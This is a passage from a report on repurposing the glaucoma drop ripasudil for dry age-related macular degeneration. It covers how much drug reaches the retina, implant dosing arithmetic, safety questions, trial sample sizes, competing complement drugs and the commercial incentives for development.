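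The vitreous contains no melanin, so the drug level there is a better guide to the amount of free drug. It fell from 0.5 µM to below 0.1 µM within six hours. This could still underestimate how much reaches the RPE, because some of the drug may get there from the choroid without passing through the vitreous.

Even 0.5 µM is 10 times the concentration that halves ROCK1's activity and almost 30 times the figure for ROCK2. Those figures come from isolated enzymes, though, and drugs of this type have to compete with ATP, the cell's fuel, for the same spot on the enzyme. The concentration needed to halve the activity is

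$$\mathrm{IC}_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[\mathrm{ATP}]}{K_m}\right)$$

where $K_i$ measures how tightly the drug binds and $K_m$ how readily the enzyme uses ATP. Pharmacodia's *Ripasudil Hydrochloride Hydrate*, a summary of Kowa's data, gives a $K_i$ of 0.023 µM for ROCK1. Suppose the cell contains 2,000 µM ATP and $K_m$ is 10 µM. The drug would then need to reach 0.023 × 201 ≈ 4.6 µM inside the cell, about 90 times the test-tube figure.

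Experiments on living cells also suggest that micromolar doses are needed. *Vascular Normalization by ROCK Inhibitor* reports that 30 µM ripasudil significantly reduced ROCK's activity in cells from human retinal blood vessels. Mao and Finnemann increased the uptake of outer segments with 5 µM of H-1152, a compound very similar to ripasudil.

The simple dose model from the second round of drugs shows what is at stake. If 100 µM gives a 1.89-fold signal, the effect at lower doses depends on $K$, the concentration that produces half of the maximum increase:

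| Free ripasudil | Fold change if K = 1 µM | Fold change if K = 20 µM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µM | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 5 µM | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 µM | 1.30 | 1.03 |

Even the vitreous level in rabbits would have some benefit if $K$ is 1 µM, but it would have almost none if $K$ is 20 µM. FutureHouse's results come from a single dose and are consistent with either value.

### From mice and rabbits to people

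A human retina will probably get less ripasudil from an eye drop than a mouse retina does. A 5-microlitre drop of the 0.4% solution contains 20 micrograms of ripasudil, or 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for a 10-gram mouse. A 40-microlitre drop of the same solution gives a 70-kilogram person almost 900 times less per kilogram. This difference matters if much of the drug reaches the mouse retina through the blood.

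*Species differences in ocular pharmacokinetics and pharmacological activities of regorafenib and pazopanib* reports on two cancer drugs given to monkeys as drops in one eye. Pazopanib reached 3.2 nanograms per gram in the retina of the treated eye and 2.8 in that of the untreated eye, so most of it must have travelled through the blood. Regorafenib was undetectable in both retinas. Ripasudil is a different molecule and penetrates the eye well, but in the first hours after a drop, its level at the front of the eye is lower in monkeys than in rabbits.

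The most encouraging human evidence comes from diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the macula. In *Effect of ripasudil on diabetic macular edema*, Minami, Song and colleagues (2019) reviewed the records of 12 eyes with this swelling, in patients who had started ripasudil for glaucoma or high eye pressure. After about a month, the centre of the retina had thinned from 439 to 395 micrometres on average, while 14 untreated eyes showed no change. Visual acuity stayed the same in both groups.

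If the drops caused the thinning, their effect reached the macula. But doctors had not assigned the treatment at random, and the treated eyes started out thicker than the untreated ones, so they had more room to improve by chance. The effect could also be indirect, for example through lower eye pressure. Measuring ripasudil in vitreous taken from patients who already need eye surgery would be more informative. This would require only a few volunteers, each given a drop the night before or the morning of the operation.

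On present evidence, the marketed eye drop probably doesn't deliver enough free drug to the human RPE to match the effect seen in cells, though it might still have a smaller effect.

### Injection and slow release

Doctors could inject ripasudil into the vitreous instead. A human vitreous holds about 4 millilitres, so 0.13 milligrams would give a concentration of 100 µM. But small molecules leave the eye quickly. If half the drug left every five hours, the concentration would drop from 100 µM to 1 µM in 5 × log₂(100) ≈ 33 hours. A monthly injection would therefore work for only a day or two each month.

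An implant that releases the drug slowly would solve this if it could hold enough. To keep a volume $V$ at concentration $C$ when the half-life is $h$, it has to release the drug at a rate of

$$R = \frac{\ln 2}{h}\,V C$$

With the same assumptions, keeping ripasudil at 100 µM in the vitreous would take 0.43 milligrams a day, or about 78 milligrams over six months, which is far too much for an implant that a doctor has to inject through a needle. Keeping it at 1 µM would take about 0.8 milligrams over six months, close to the 0.7 milligrams of steroid in Ozurdex, an implant already in use. An implant is realistic only if ripasudil works at low micromolar concentrations, which is the strongest practical reason to test lower doses in cells.

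Other groups have developed ways to deliver ROCK inhibitors inside the eye. *Rho-Kinase Inhibitors for the Treatment of Refractory Diabetic Macular Oedema* describes a biodegradable implant that releases AR-13503, a ROCK inhibitor related to netarsudil. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* describes ripasudil enclosed in tiny fat bubbles as a treatment for scarring inside the eye. To test safety, the researchers injected 0.1 millilitres at 2 mM into rabbits' eyes and followed them for four weeks. If all the ripasudil were released at once, its concentration in the eye would be roughly 130 µM.

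Aiming for 100 µM at the retina would be unwise even if it were possible, because ripasudil is less selective at high doses. Pharmacodia's summary lists no binding to a range of other receptors at 1 µM, but at 39.5 µM the drug halves the current through hERG, a potassium channel that is important in the heart. Eye drops produce far lower concentrations in the blood, but the hERG result shows that ROCK is not the drug's only target at the dose FutureHouse used.

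### Tests to do before a trial

The next cell experiment should use outer segments, mature RPE cells from several donors, and doses from about 0.1 to 100 µM. If the effect disappears below 30 µM, a developer should look for a stronger ROCK inhibitor rather than continue with ripasudil.

Animal tests are harder to design because no animal gets human dry AMD. Mice and rats have no macula and live for two or three years, while the human disease develops over decades. Y-27632 already works in the RPE of RCS rats, but these rats lack working MerTK, so a good result in them would be weak evidence that ripasudil helps people whose MerTK works.

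A more useful animal study would start with healthy old animals. Researchers could treat them with ripasudil, count the packets of outer segment inside their RPE at several times of day, and measure the free drug in the same eyes. This would show whether the drug increases phagocytosis in a living eye. It might not, if active MerTK already keeps ROCK activity low.

They would also have to count the packets again some hours later. If the RPE held more packets than usual in the morning but the usual number by evening, it would be taking up more and digesting them. If the extra packets were still there in the evening, the drug would be adding to the backlog.

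Years of constant stimulation could harm the RPE in other ways. If it kept removing outer segments faster than they grow, the eye would become less sensitive to light. An implant would block ROCK all day, not just around the morning burst, and nobody knows whether that matters. Drops deliver the drug in pulses, which might suit the daily rhythm better, although the drug stored in melanin would make the pulses less distinct.

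Another concern is that ripasudil could weaken the seal between RPE cells and let fluid into the retina. According to Pharmacodia, it weakened the barrier that monkey cells from the eye's drainage canal form in a dish, which probably helps it lower eye pressure. However, Minami and colleagues cite work in mice suggesting that ripasudil reduces retinal swelling by regulating the seals between cells. The effect evidently depends on the tissue, and it is easy to measure in a sheet of cultured RPE.

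The existing toxicology is of limited help. Pharmacodia reports that monkeys tolerated a 2.0% drop four times a day for a year, about ten times the human daily amount. It describes this dose as harmless but also notes deaths in the study without explaining them. These tests also covered only drops. If ripasudil drops are safe for the retina because so little of the drug gets there, their safety record wouldn't apply to an implant.

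Melanin binding can be a problem in long treatments. Chloroquine, a malaria drug that binds melanin very tightly, can damage the retina after years of use. Ripasudil's binding is about 35 times weaker by Kowa's measure, which is fairly reassuring, but regulators would still expect a long study in pigmented animals.

### What a trial would have to measure

Most trials in geographic atrophy measure how fast the dead patches grow, as Retinal Physician's *Early phase drugs in development for dry AMD* explains. Doctors photograph the natural glow of lipofuscin in the RPE, and the patches look dark because the RPE there is gone. The measurement is objective and changes faster than visual acuity, which can stay good until a patch reaches the centre of the macula.

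These trials have to be large because growth varies so much between patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

patients, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the growth. Suppose the patches grow by 2 mm² a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 mm². Detecting a 20% slowing takes 166 patients per group, and a 10% slowing takes 663, before allowing for people who drop out.

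A drug can look effective in a smaller trial and then fail in larger ones. Lampalizumab, an antibody fragment that blocks the immune system's complement proteins, slowed lesion growth by about 20% in a phase 2 trial but failed in two phase 3 trials, CHROMA and SPECTRI, which together had almost 1,900 patients.

Geographic atrophy may also be the wrong stage for this drug. Ripasudil can't revive dead RPE cells, so it could only protect the cells around a patch of atrophy, and those may be too sick to respond. Treating people who have drusen but no atrophy makes more biological sense, but many of them won't get worse for years, so a trial would have to run longer or measure something other than progression. It could measure dark adaptation, the time the eye takes to recover its sensitivity after a bright flash, which is often slow in early AMD.

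Many patients in a trial of drops would guess which treatment they got if two thirds of the treated group had red eyes and only 13% of the placebo group did. This would matter little for the area of a patch, which graders can measure without seeing the patient, but more for reading an eye chart, where people who believe in their treatment may try harder. A placebo that also causes redness would help, though an ethics committee might object.

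### The treatments it would compete with

In February 2023, Ophthalmology Times Europe's *Dry AMD* (2023) could still report that no effective treatment had approval. US regulators approved pegcetacoplan (Syfovre) that same month and avacincaptad pegol (Izervay) in August. Both block complement, and doctors inject them into the eye monthly or, for pegcetacoplan, every other month if they prefer. The main trials compared them with sham injections:

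| Drug, given monthly | Trial | Slowing of growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegcetacoplan | OAKS | 22% | 2 years |
| Pegcetacoplan | DERBY | 19% | 2 years |
| Avacincaptad pegol | GATHER1 | 27% | 1 year |
| Avacincaptad pegol | GATHER2 | 14% | 1 year |

The two drugs' figures aren't directly comparable because the GATHER trials used the square root of each patch's area, which is more like a measure of its width.

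These benefits are modest, and patients don't notice them. On average, neither drug preserved visual acuity better than sham injections, and the European Medicines Agency refused to approve pegcetacoplan in 2024 because slower lesion growth had not led to better everyday vision. A trial of ripasudil that measured only lesion growth might therefore satisfy US regulators but not European ones. Pegcetacoplan also increases the risk of wet AMD, which developed over two years in about 12% of patients on monthly injections and 3% of those on sham. ROCK inhibitors reduce blood vessel growth in animals, so ripasudil might carry less of this risk, though nobody has tested the combination.

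US regulators have also authorised Valeda, a light treatment for earlier dry AMD. Vitamin and mineral supplements may be a cheaper way to help. According to Retina Today (2025), new analyses of two old trials found that supplements slowed the spread of atrophy towards the centre of vision by 33% and 30% over about three years. The trials weren't designed to test this, so the results are less certain than they may appear.

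Four more drugs were in phase 3 for geographic atrophy in late 2025. Vonaprument and cemdisiran act on complement, elamipretide on the cell's energy supply, and tinlarebant on the delivery of vitamin A to the eye. Retina Today's *Retina Pipeline 2026* lists dozens of other candidates, none of them a ROCK inhibitor. It has no category for phagocytosis. The closest category is lipid metabolism, with five candidates, and ripasudil would fit there if the rise in *ABCA1* turned out to matter.

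Some of the most striking recent results come from replacing the RPE. Retinal Physician reports on 14 people with advanced geographic atrophy who received ASP7317, RPE cells made from embryonic stem cells. After 26 weeks, they could read between 4 and 10.5 more letters on an eye chart with the treated eye, depending on the dose group. The lowest-dose group improved the most, which would be unexpected if the cells caused the gain, but each group had only three to six patients. Sen reports in *Adult stem cells show therapeutic promise in treating vision loss* that, in a trial of RPE cells grown from donors' eyes, six people could read 21 more letters after a year. Patients in both trials knew they had been treated, so some of the improvement may have come from trying harder on the eye chart.

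In *Retina research could potentially bring new AMD treatment options*, Shen and Vernyi (2026) also highlight the PRIMAvera trial of an electronic implant in retinas that had lost their photoreceptors, and the ArMaDa trial of a gene therapy. Implants and transplants require surgery and are for eyes that have already lost cells. If ripasudil has a role, it is earlier in the disease, when most of the RPE is still alive and surgery would be hard to justify.

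### What repurposing saves, and who would pay

A developer testing the glaucoma drop at its usual dose in dry AMD could probably skip most of the early safety work and go almost straight to a small trial in patients. If the drop is too weak and an implant is needed instead, the developer would save much less work, because the implant would need new manufacturing, new toxicology and a new first trial in people.

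Repurposing a drug doesn't reduce the size of the large efficacy trials it needs. ITIF cites a projection that AI could cut the time and cost of drug discovery and preclinical work by 25% to 50%. For an existing eye drop like ripasudil, much of that work is already done, and most of what remains is clinical trials, which the projection doesn't cover.

Companies have little financial incentive to pay for those trials. In Japan, the eight-year period that protected Kowa's data from generic competitors ended in September 2022. A company could try to patent the use of ripasudil in dry AMD, but FutureHouse's preprint has been public since May 2025, which makes such a patent harder to get. The patent would also be hard to enforce where doctors can prescribe the existing glaucoma drop off-label.

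A slow-release implant would be better protected from competition, since it could have its own patents and a bottle of drops couldn't replace it. Protection may also be better in the United States, where the first approval of a new active ingredient brings five years of exclusivity, but Kowa could use that for a corneal treatment before anyone has a retinal one ready. Kowa is the obvious company to develop ripasudil further because it owns the data, but its recent trials suggest that it sees the drug's future in treating the front of the eye.

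A study of existing patients would cost far less than a trial. Some people in Japan who have taken ripasudil for glaucoma must also have dry AMD, and their clinics will often have photographed their retinas over several years. Researchers could compare how fast dry AMD advanced in these patients and in similar ones on other glaucoma drops, much as Minami and colleagues did for diabetic swelling. Geographic atrophy is less common in Japan than in Europe or the United States, so the study would need records from many hospitals. It couldn't prove that ripasudil works, because doctors give the drug to patients whose glaucoma is harder to treat. But if several hundred patients on ripasudil did no better than the rest, few companies would want to fund a trial.
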